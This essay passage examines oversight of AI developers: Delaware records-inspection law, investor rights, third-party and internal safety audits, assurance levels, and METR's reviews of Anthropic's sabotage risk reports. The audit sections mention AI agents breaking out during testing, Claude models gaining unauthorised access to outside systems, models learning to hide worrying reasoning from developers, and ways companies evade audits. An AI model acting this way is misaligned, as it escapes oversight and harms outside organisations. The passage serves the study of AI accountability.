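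The inference partly solves the completeness problem, because it makes a missing record count against the company. But it applies only if the shareholder asked for the right documents and the company claims to have handed over everything. It is also weaker than proof, because directors can testify later in the case that they did discuss the subject, and a judge has to decide whether to believe them.

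Other board papers may settle that question. Renck (2026), in *Another “Minute About Minutes*, describes an August 2026 case in which directors gave conflicting testimony about whether they had discussed a matter. The judge concluded that they probably had, because the agenda listed it, the slides covered it, and the board was unlikely to have skipped a whole section of a two-day meeting. An AI developer's board agenda and slides on a new model could similarly support or undermine a brief line in the minutes.

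A court can infer only a limited amount about the decision itself. Strine declined to examine how effective an oversight system had been. The law encourages boards to hear about dangers but mostly leaves the response to their judgment. If Blue Bell's board had received a monthly listeria report, discussed it and wrongly decided that cleaning would be enough, Marchand would probably have lost.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

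Before 2025, Delaware courts had steadily widened what shareholders could inspect. Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025) explains that shareholders could obtain emails and other electronic messages if formal board documents were not enough for their purpose. Corporate lawyers complained about the cost, and companies had begun threatening to incorporate elsewhere.

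Delaware amended Section 220 in March 2025. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the change also applies to earlier events, except where a shareholder had made a demand or gone to court by 17 February. Taft's *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21* notes that the legislature replaced a catch-all category of "other books and records" with an exhaustive list of nine types of record. These include the company's charter and bylaws, annual financial statements, minutes of shareholder and board meetings, materials given to the board in connection with a decision, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Such questionnaires might have been useful in Rankin's case if Blue Bell had been a listed company.

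Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) adds that companies may redact irrelevant material and restrict how shareholders use what they receive. A company can also require that every document it produces counts as part of any later complaint, which makes selective quotation harder because the judge can read the rest.

Two exceptions remain. If the company has no minutes for a meeting, a court can order it to produce a functional equivalent. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21’s Amended Books and Records* reports that this means one or more documents from which a reasonable person would learn substantially the same things as from minutes. For anything else, such as emails about minutes that do exist, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

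When the amendment passed, Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) raised the possibility that the compelling-need exception might be applied so broadly that the rule would have little effect. There is little sign of that so far. In August 2026, shareholders in the software company Dayforce pointed to differences between its minutes and its public account of a merger, and to private board sessions that seemed to have no minutes of their own. Renck writes that gaps like these used to be enough to get shareholders informal board materials. The court found that the Dayforce shareholders had a credible basis to investigate but still refused them access to those materials.

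Marchand could probably bring much the same case today, because it relied on minutes and on what they left out. Boeing's shareholders might find it harder, since they also relied on emails between the chief executive and directors. Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, shareholders can demand a much wider range of documents, as Marchand was entitled to do. The amendment mainly affects whether they have enough evidence to survive that motion.

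### Reasons to write less down

If shareholders can read the minutes, companies have a reason to put less in them, because a director's recorded worry about a product could become evidence in a lawsuit. Lawyers often advise boards to record topics and decisions but leave out who said what. A company can also ask its lawyers to run a safety review so that it can claim legal privilege, the right to keep confidential legal advice out of court. At an AI developer, either practice could keep shareholders from seeing a dissent like the one Larkmoor's head of testing recorded. Sutskever's disappearing email at OpenAI suggests that people sometimes avoid the official record for other reasons too.

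Law firms mostly answer that missing records are dangerous too. After the Blue Bell ruling, Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) told boards to prioritise critical risks and keep records that show they did. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) adds that directors should document safety oversight in a form the company can produce to shareholders. A privileged memo is a poor defence because the company has to give up the privilege to use it.

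Attorney-client privilege protects only communications made to get legal advice, so copying a lawyer into an engineering report doesn't make the test results secret. In a 2014 case about alleged bribery at Walmart, Delaware's Supreme Court held that shareholders who show good cause can sometimes inspect even privileged material.

The law firms are right that leaving safety out of the minutes is risky, but their argument does not support detailed minutes. A board can avoid most of the risk that Blue Bell ran by setting up a safety committee and recording that the committee met, received a report and asked questions. These minutes would show that the directors were told about safety, but not that one of them wanted to delay a launch or that a scientist thought the tests were inadequate.

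The 2025 amendment probably made this worse. Courts used to give shareholders access to emails when minutes were too thin, so boards had a reason to write full minutes. That reason is now much weaker. A company with no minutes has to hand over their functional equivalent, while a company with brief minutes can insist that a shareholder meet a heavier burden of proof to get more. Brief minutes may therefore be safer for a company than none, and perhaps safer than candid ones.

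### What this means for AI developers

Blue Bell was privately held, so shareholders of an AI developer can use these laws even if the company isn't listed. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* drew that lesson from the case. The developer's state of incorporation matters more.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies must file before selling shares to the public. The registration had not yet taken effect. OpenAI's main business is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reports that it filed its own draft paperwork in June 2026. The filing was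 confidential, so investors could not read what it contained about safety governance.

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas two years earlier. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, reported that it was due to list on 11 June. Texas changed its own law in 2025. Shareholders there generally cannot inspect emails or text messages unless those carried out a corporate action, and a listed company can require them to hold up to 3% of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. For a company of SpaceX's size, that would exclude nearly everyone except large funds and Musk.

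Delaware's list of nine categories covers boards and their committees, but executives make many of the safety decisions at AI developers. At Anthropic, the sign-off from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the test results and any objections fall under the list only if someone takes them to the board. A shareholder could ask to see the minutes in which the board approved version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but would find it much harder to get records of an ordinary release.

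When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, remained a committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the business. Because the foundation has no shareholders, an investor in the business may or may not be able to use Section 220 to get the committee's minutes, and OpenAI would have good grounds to resist.

Directors of an AI developer could also answer a Caremark claim by arguing that their duty doesn't cover releasing a powerful model, because that is a business risk. Courts are more willing to fault directors for ignoring legal duties than for taking business risks, and Blue Bell and Boeing sold products under detailed safety laws. The directors' argument is getting weaker as states pass AI safety laws, and it would be awkward for a company that has publicly described its own products as potentially catastrophic. Shareholders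 would also have to show that the company suffered a loss. If a dangerous release hurts nobody, or hurts only people who never sue, shareholders have little to recover.

Investors can learn more from Anthropic's prospectus than they could before, mainly about who holds power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI developers, concludes that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. With the employees' votes, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust may not be able to block an unsafe decision by the founders. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it still looks more like a general governance body than one devoted to AI safety.

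Mowshowitz also finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. The filing does commit the company to embedded outside evaluators. Mowshowitz has strong views on AI risk and might be hard to satisfy. But companies write prospectuses to sell shares, so Anthropic may well sound calmer to investors than to its own researchers.

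A statement in a prospectus still carries more legal weight than one in a blog post. Investors who buy in the offering can sue over a material false statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company therefore has a strong reason not to claim falsely that a committee approved every model, and an equally strong reason to avoid the claim altogether.

### What investors can bargain for

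A large private investor doesn't have to rely on Section 220. Before committing money, it can ask to read the safety committee's minutes and refuse to invest if the company says no. It can also ask for warranties, which are statements of fact in the contract that entitle it to damages if they are untrue. For example, Larkmoor might warrant that it had changed no release thresholds in the past year except those listed in an attached schedule. The company's lawyers would then have to ask staff about changes and list the one in March, or expose the company to a claim. A warranty of this kind is still only the company's word, but it covers changes missing from the records and makes the company liable if it is false.

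Investors can also negotiate information rights, such as regular financial reports and visits to inspect records. These rights typically concern money, and most end when the company lists on a stock exchange. An investor could ask for prompt notice of a failed safety test or a change to the safety framework, but a developer with plenty of willing investors can refuse.

A board seat gives the best access, because Delaware directors can inspect far more than shareholders can, but it doesn't guarantee influence. When Blue Bell ran short of cash after the recall, a fund called Moo Partners provided a $125 million credit facility, paid $100 million for the right to buy 42% of the company, and negotiated a director with five of the board's 15 votes. That director proposed that Paul Kruse stop serving as both chief executive and chairman, and the board agreed. When Kruse threatened to resign as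 chief executive, the board reversed its decision, with only two directors voting against the reversal. A seat doesn't guarantee good information either, as OpenAI's former directors found.

Some investors in AI companies have few rights beyond their financial stake. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Robert Moran, the shareholder in Wright's case, had even less leverage. He was the largest outside shareholder in Unation, an events platform, and its former chief executive, yet he said the company had withheld detailed financial statements from him. Although Unation never properly defended the suit, the ruling came six months after Moran filed it, and an AI developer might release several models in that time.

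A shareholder in a public company mostly receives the same information as every other shareholder. In the United States, listed companies publish annual and quarterly reports, announce certain major events within days, and, before shareholders vote on directors, describe the board's role in overseeing risk. They must disclose a serious cyberattack, but no rule specifically requires them to announce that they have loosened a safety threshold. Delaware's public benefit corporations must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how they have pursued their public benefit. The company writes this report, and Delaware does not require an independent check.

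### What a financial auditor checks

Independent auditors examine a listed company's financial reporting, and their work is not designed to detect a breakdown in its safety process. They give an opinion on whether the financial statements fairly present the company's position in all material respects. At large listed companies, they also audit the internal controls over financial reporting, which are meant to prevent significant errors in those statements. US rules allow a newly listed company to leave the audit of controls out of its first annual report.

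Anthropic's prospectus illustrates the questions that financial auditors deal with. According to Mowshowitz, the company's operations brought in cash, but it had a paper loss of about $80 billion because a rise in its share price forced it to revalue notes that investors held. It also had roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. A company's accountants judge whether it has valued such notes correctly and described such commitments fully, but they do not assess whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

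At Larkmoor, a financial auditor would check that customers paid for L3 and that the company recorded the revenue in the right period. The auditor could test a sample of invoices, find no errors and give a clean opinion without learning that the threshold had changed. The change would matter to the audit only if it affected the accounts, for instance because customers had sued and Larkmoor needed to set money aside. Even then, the auditor would be estimating the cost of the release, not judging whether the committee should have approved it.

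Boeing's auditor, Deloitte, gave the company's 2018 accounts a clean opinion in February 2019, a few weeks before the second crash. There is no reason to think Deloitte did its job badly. Boeing's accounts reflected the danger only later that year, when the company recorded billions of dollars in charges to compensate airlines for planes they could not fly.

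## How an auditor would test a release decision

Deloitte could give Boeing's accounts a clean opinion because nobody had hired it to examine how Boeing judged its planes to be safe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers hire outsiders to review whether they comply with their safety frameworks, with a separate "adequacy review" to judge the framework itself.

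Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews, but Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on conducting them.

### Who reviews, against what, and who finds out

No existing type of firm has all the skills the work needs. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to check compliance and handle secret material, but they know little about advanced AI. Organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, understand advanced AI but know little about checking compliance or handling secret material. Homewood and colleagues also consider consultancies, law firms, security auditors and small AI audit firms. They suggest that one of the Big Four lead the review, with an evaluation organisation as subcontractor. Sharing the work can make it unclear who is responsible for what, because each may assume the other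 checked something.

The reviewer then has to turn the framework into items they can check. The easiest method is to grade each promise as written, but the reviewer must decide, for example, whether one email to a friendly professor counts as seeking outside feedback on a report. A more exact method is to break each promise into controls, which are specific procedures the reviewer can mark as present or absent, and test a random sample of them.

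Larkmoor's promise to hold back models above the threshold could become controls such as "the approval cites the framework version in force when testing began" and "nobody approves their own proposal to change a threshold". But the company, or a firm it pays, would normally write the controls before the review starts. If Larkmoor left out the second control, a reviewer could mark every control as present without mentioning that Brandt had both proposed and approved a change to the threshold.

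Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers, from the least to the most revealing:

- Structural evidence shows how the company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from management.
- Procedural evidence, such as approval emails, request tickets and internal reports, shows how the company puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings and watching people work.
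- Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and tests that the reviewer runs.

The authors combine these options into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
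| Criteria | The framework as written | A few controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to any work | Delay to some work until it complies in a few key areas | Delay to some work until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

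A minimalist review would probably pass Larkmoor. The reviewer would see the current framework, an approval and a signed statement that the two agree. Duarte's objection is in the procedural tier, which the reviewer would not examine. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural evidence gives little assurance about what staff do, but they think the first two packages are feasible for a leading developer's first review. An investor who hears only that a well-known accounting firm has reviewed a developer's compliance should therefore not be much reassured.

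Even the comprehensive package leaves the final decision with the company. Homewood and colleagues would let a developer choose in advance which failures should delay its work, and then decide which of the reviewer's findings to accept, so a developer that disputes a finding could go ahead with the release.

### Benefits, costs and the authors' replies

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because people tend to do better work when they know someone will check it. Staff may also tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. The board would get a more detailed account than the public, but competitors could also use what is published. For example, Anthropic's conditional promises to delay a model depend partly on how strong its competitors' safety arguments are, and it could use a published review of a competitor as evidence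 of that strength.

The reviewer is also a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They argue that a developer can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers, logging every file they open and making them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Their argument is fairly convincing, since banks and cloud providers already let outsiders review their security, and a reviewer may find weaknesses that the company has missed.

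Reviews also take money and staff time. Some of this burden is the same for small and large companies, so small developers may be unable to undergo reviews. Two suggested remedies are to appoint one person to handle the reviewer's requests and to fix obvious problems through an internal review beforehand. The second has a drawback for outsiders, who would learn about the company's condition after it had prepared for inspection rather than in an ordinary month.

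A review can also reach the wrong conclusion. The reviewer may be lenient in the hope of being hired again, or the framework may be so vague that almost any conduct complies with it. Homewood and colleagues reply that reviewers have reputations to protect, and that companies can replace phrases like "may also solicit external expert input" with a statement of when they will seek it. Until then, reviewers can list the commitments that are too vague to test, which would be useful even in an otherwise favourable report.

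Self-censorship is harder to deal with. Employees may fear retaliation, have a financial interest in the launch, or worry that a candid answer will later help someone prove that the company was negligent. The paper recommends anonymous reporting, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear instructions about what staff may tell reviewers. But anonymity offers little protection when only three people attended a meeting. And after OpenAI fired three researchers in a dispute partly about their contact with outside evaluators, staff may want stronger assurance than management's encouragement to speak freely.

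### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit unit avoids some of these problems because its members already work inside the company's security controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit in which a chief audit executive would plan audits around the largest risks, the board would approve the plan, and the auditors would report their findings to the board and management.

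Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. A governance audit, which covers release gates and the power to override them, is the cheapest, and its findings stay current longest. But it can miss technical failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach, but had left a known software flaw unpatched. Gomez and colleagues therefore want governance audits to draw on evidence from the technical systems too.

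Annual audits can also fall behind releases. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but the paper cites an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. By the time an annual audit reported on a release process, the company could have used that process for three more models. The paper suggests adding automated monitoring and rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, although these reviews give only limited assurance.

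Internal audits are less useful to outsiders because the company pays the auditors, the board approves what they examine, and nobody has to publish what they find. A developer may also recruit auditors from its own safety team, because few other people understand the systems, and they may then have to judge controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". They favour bringing in outside specialists for some audits, which adds expertise and credibility. But the report still goes to the board, so investors and the public would learn nothing from it unless the company chose to publish it.

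### Following L3 through an audit

Suppose Larkmoor gives an outside auditor full access, and the auditor starts with the release approval of 10 March.

The approval relies on a clause in version 2.1 of the framework that permits release below 30%. L3 scored 24%, so the release appears to comply. The auditor then notices that the clause took effect the evening before, and looks up the rules for amending the framework. If those rules forbid people from approving their own proposals, the amendment was invalid, the 20% threshold still applied, and Larkmoor broke its own framework. If the rules don't address self-approval, a strict compliance reviewer has to record the release as compliant. Either way, a useful report would give the date of the change.

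The auditor next opens the original files from test run T-88 and counts the successes, rather than relying on the summary the committee saw. The folder may contain other runs that nobody cited. If L3 had scored 31% in one of them, the auditor would ask who chose to cite the run with the lower score.

Duarte's recalculation excludes the 26 tasks that free tools can do, which lowers L3's successes from 48 to 38. L3 therefore completed only 10 of those 26 tasks, so Brandt's argument, even if it is right, applies to only 10 of L3's 48 successes. The committee could have worked this out by subtraction, and the auditor can ask whether anyone did.

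The auditor asks that question in separate interviews, so that people can't adjust their answers to match. Brandt, Duarte, Osei, Ito and Lindqvist each explain when they first heard of the 30% figure, what information the committee had, and why Lindqvist did not chair it on 9 March. If Ito remembers seeing Duarte's recalculation and the others do not, the auditor can check the meeting papers. Agreement between their accounts is weaker evidence, because they may have talked beforehand.

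The auditor then reruns some of the tests, using the same build and settings as the original tests. Park had already rerun 20 tasks, but works on Duarte's team and may have chosen them for convenience, so the auditor picks 40 at random. About 10 of the 40 should succeed if the true score is 24%, and about 17 if it is 42%. The rerun would probably expose a badly misreported result, but it could not reliably distinguish 24% from 20%, at which about 8 should succeed. L3 may still complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the auditor looks into individual mismatches before accusing anyone.

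To check that customers are using the model the committee reviewed, the auditor compares the fingerprint of the weights on Larkmoor's servers with the one in the approval. Where that isn't possible, Brundage and colleagues suggest statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output that help identify it. The auditor also compares the filters and the system prompt with those used in the tests. Park's comparison on launch day doesn't cover any changes Larkmoor has made since.

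### What a sample can find

Nobody could do all this for every release, so auditors usually examine a sample. Suppose Larkmoor has logged 40 releases, including updates and internal versions, and 4 of them skipped a required gate. The auditor picks 10 at random. The chance of missing all 4 is the number of ways to choose 10 releases from the 36 good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 10 from all 40:

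C(36,10) / C(40,10) = 254,186,856 / 847,660,528 ≈ 0.30

The chance of finding at least one of them is therefore 1 − 0.30, or about 70%. With a sample of 20, it rises to about 95%. But if only one release had skipped the gate, a sample of 10 would find it 25% of the time, and that release might be the dangerous one.

A clean sample can also miss many failures. If 9 of the 40 releases had skipped the gate, an auditor who sampled 10 would still have about a 5% chance of finding none of them. A careful auditor would therefore report how many releases they examined and how many failures they could have missed.

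The auditor doesn't need to sample for a simple check. Software can check in minutes whether each of the 40 releases has an approval dated before it went live. The auditor can then save the sample for interviews and reruns, and add any release that looks unusual, such as one approved late at night before a product announcement. These added releases are good places to look for problems, but the auditor has to leave them out of the calculation above, which assumes the releases were chosen at random.

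Now suppose the staff never logged the 4 releases that skipped the gate. The log lists only the other 36, which all went through the gate, so the auditor will find no failures whether they sample 10 releases or examine all 36.

### Looking for releases outside the log

To find a release that is missing from the log, the auditor has to start from another system, probably the deployment system, which directs users' requests to particular models. The product won't work unless that system has an accurate list of what is running. The auditor takes the fingerprint of every model that received requests during the year and looks for a matching approval in the log. Any fingerprint without an approval would be a lead, although some might turn out to belong to harmless test copies.

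An auditor can use computing records to find models that never reached customers, a method Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. The auditor adds up the processor time that Larkmoor attributes to known training runs and services, and compares the total with what its processors could have supplied. If a tenth of the time is unexplained, the company may be keeping poor records, leaving processors idle or running a model it has not disclosed. Invoices from a cloud provider are particularly useful because Larkmoor did not write them.

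Compute records reveal large activities much better than small ones. Switching off a safety filter or copying a model's weights to a USB stick uses hardly any extra computing. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors in less demanding audits to largely trust the company's figures.

Other sources can fill some of the gaps. Customer contracts may name a model that has no approval, and security records show who had permission to use an internal version. Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing public documents with private ones and paying bounties to whistleblowers. An employee who knows about a fifth model can save the auditor weeks of searching.

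Larkmoor controls most of these systems too, and could falsify them if it were determined to. But different teams maintain the deployment list, the computing records and the customer bills, so it would have to change them all consistently and rely on many people to stay quiet. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, much as the Delaware courts do when a company fails to produce minutes it should have.

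### When a true finding misleads

An auditor's finding that L3 passed through every gate correctly would not show that Larkmoor handles risk well. Concluding that it does would be an abstraction error, of which Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds.

"Portfolio blindness" means examining the best-behaved or best-known system while a riskier one runs elsewhere. "Configuration drift" occurs when the company changes the filters or tools around a model after the audit. Larkmoor's unlogged releases would cause the first error, and its altered filters would cause the second.

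Another error is to assume that a system is safe because each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a dangerous request in a single conversation but do the same work when software splits it into steps that each look harmless. The last error is to judge security by the public service alone. A company may protect that service carefully but leave its training computers exposed, and a thief who copies the weights from those computers can run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

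An audit of one release could miss an incident like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, which a review of models approved for sale would not have covered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further, arguing that tests on a finished model could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

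Apollo also wants outsiders to examine training itself, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They would review, among other things, each change the developer made during training and the reason for it. A developer that notices worrying reasoning in a model might adjust the training, see less worrying reasoning and carry on. Each adjustment may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned only to hide what the developer was watching for. An auditor who starts at the release decision would see a final result that looks clean. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to be paid for the work, but the argument doesn't depend on who carries out the reviews.

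### Four levels of assurance

How much an audit can rule out depends on how long it lasts and what the auditor is allowed to see. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels that reflect this. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Model through an outside connection; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
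| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; decision records; staff in several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of tests; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant internal messages; power to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
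| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including short-notice inspections of buildings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The methods also differ by level. At AAL-1, the auditor runs tests, reads what the company provides and interviews a few key people. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and compares release checklists with what staff say happened. At AAL-3, auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 is designed for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, so auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Several teams work separately, and technicians take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering.

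Most of the work on L3 above belongs at AAL-2. One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for that level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment." At AAL-1, an auditor might well accept Larkmoor's word that it followed the gate. An AAL-2 audit could miss the four unlogged releases, because auditors at that level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical of the rest.

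Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This is reasonable given the cost of audits and the shortage of auditors, but a company could meet AAL-2 while running a system that its auditors do not know about.

### How the readiness dates have held up

The estimate for AAL-2 depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. In August 2026, slightly after the estimated date, AVERI, the institute Brundage leads, tried one way to protect them. It tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights or showing Google the test questions. Google DeepMind (2026) explained that a model's score is less trustworthy if the model has already seen the questions.

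According to MINT Research, both sides approved the software in advance. They then sent the encrypted weights and questions to a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents neither side can read while the program runs. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

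In the pilot, the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was genuine. The pilot tested only a model small enough to run on one processor, and nobody published its score. The method also reveals nothing about who approved the model. Still, it added less than 5% to the computing, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review, so later tests may be cheaper.

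Access to people and records has improved faster. In August, a three-person team published a METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack after spending six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewing about 1,300 transcripts. The team had far more access than it would have had by testing a model from outside, but the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. An AAL-3 auditor could have investigated that question without asking permission.

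In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes those agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

The AAL-2 estimate therefore looks roughly right for access, if a little early, but access only makes an audit possible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter, so a few months of access would not be enough.

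AAL-3 audits now look unlikely to start by early 2027. Brundage and colleagues estimated that they could start by then if large investments began soon. An AAL-3 audit needs several accredited auditors, freedom to examine anything, and payment from someone other than the company. The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn don't yet have all of that. AAL-4 is further away still, because much of its hardware checking is at an early stage.

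### The objection about standards and paperwork

A sceptic might say that this is premature because auditors have no agreed standard for a safe release and will tend to reward what they can count. Homewood and colleagues unintentionally provide an example. Their sample controls for keeping a safety argument accurate after release are two named monitors, a procedure for reporting incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A company could have all of these in place even if its safety argument was wrong.

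A company's paperwork can even improve while its safety gets worse. Once the company knows what the auditor counts, it can assign staff to produce signatures and meeting notes instead of running harder tests. Brundage and colleagues accept that this could happen, and add that standards usually take years to revise while AI changes within months. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

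An auditor can test specific claims instead of looking for a general standard of safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove what a developer says about the safety of its systems. For example, an auditor doesn't need an industry standard to test the claim "No model served customers this year without a prior approval." But if the developer chooses the claims, it can avoid the ones it expects to fail, so the auditor should be able to add some.

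The objection applies most strongly to reviews that cover only policies and minutes. An auditor who reruns tests and searches the deployment system is checking what happened, which is harder to make look better through paperwork. Neither check shows whether 20% or 30% was the right threshold.

It is also unclear who would conduct these audits. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Suitable auditors are scarce, and some are controversial. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked certain evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Anthropic is also using the consultancy Accenture, which might satisfy those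 critics, but Homewood and colleagues rated consultancies in general as weak in both frontier AI and compliance reviews.

Brundage and colleagues propose training programmes and formal accreditation to increase the supply of auditors, and a body like the PCAOB to inspect their work. They also suggest some legal protection for auditors acting in good faith. An audit firm is usually much smaller than its client, and it may turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit, if it fears a ruinous lawsuit.

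The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, asks each company to use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. This would help readers judge how reliable audits are. If two teams with the same access to Larkmoor reached opposite conclusions about L3, an investor would learn that the answer depended heavily on whom the company had hired.

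## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and a longer assessment of its own. For this work, METR read material that Anthropic does not publish, so readers can compare the company's public statements with the conclusions of an outsider who saw more.

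METR agreed with Anthropic in all five reviews that the risk was low, but it was much less willing to agree that Anthropic had shown this.

### Two reports on sabotage

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial version of the kind of report that its policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the company's models might act on unintended goals and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It describes the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

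In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR agreed with the report's conclusion. According to the review, Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages changed the argument. METR and Anthropic also each revised their documents after hearing from the other. This helps remove mistakes, but readers can't tell how good the argument was before METR helped improve it.

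METR openly acknowledged how much it had taken on trust. It expected verification to become more important over time, and said its practices would not withstand a developer trying to manipulate the review.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again put the risk at very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. METR (2026) received a copy of the report with five passages that the public version left out, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also had evidence from outside Anthropic, such as its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

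METR handled revisions better this time. It separately reviewed the report Anthropic published on 11 February and a revised draft it received on 3 March. METR published both reviews with a list of the differences, and promised another review if the final public text changed in a way that affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic made corrections.

Apparently, neither Anthropic nor METR knew about one relevant event. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a set that their first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving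 an early version of Opus 4.6.

The incident had therefore already happened when METR reviewed the sabotage report on that model. Knowing about it might not have changed METR's conclusion, but METR could have asked two dozen more questions without learning of it, because the people answering did not know either. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. It found the fourth incident in August because an outsider had asked for the files, though it might have found it eventually anyway.

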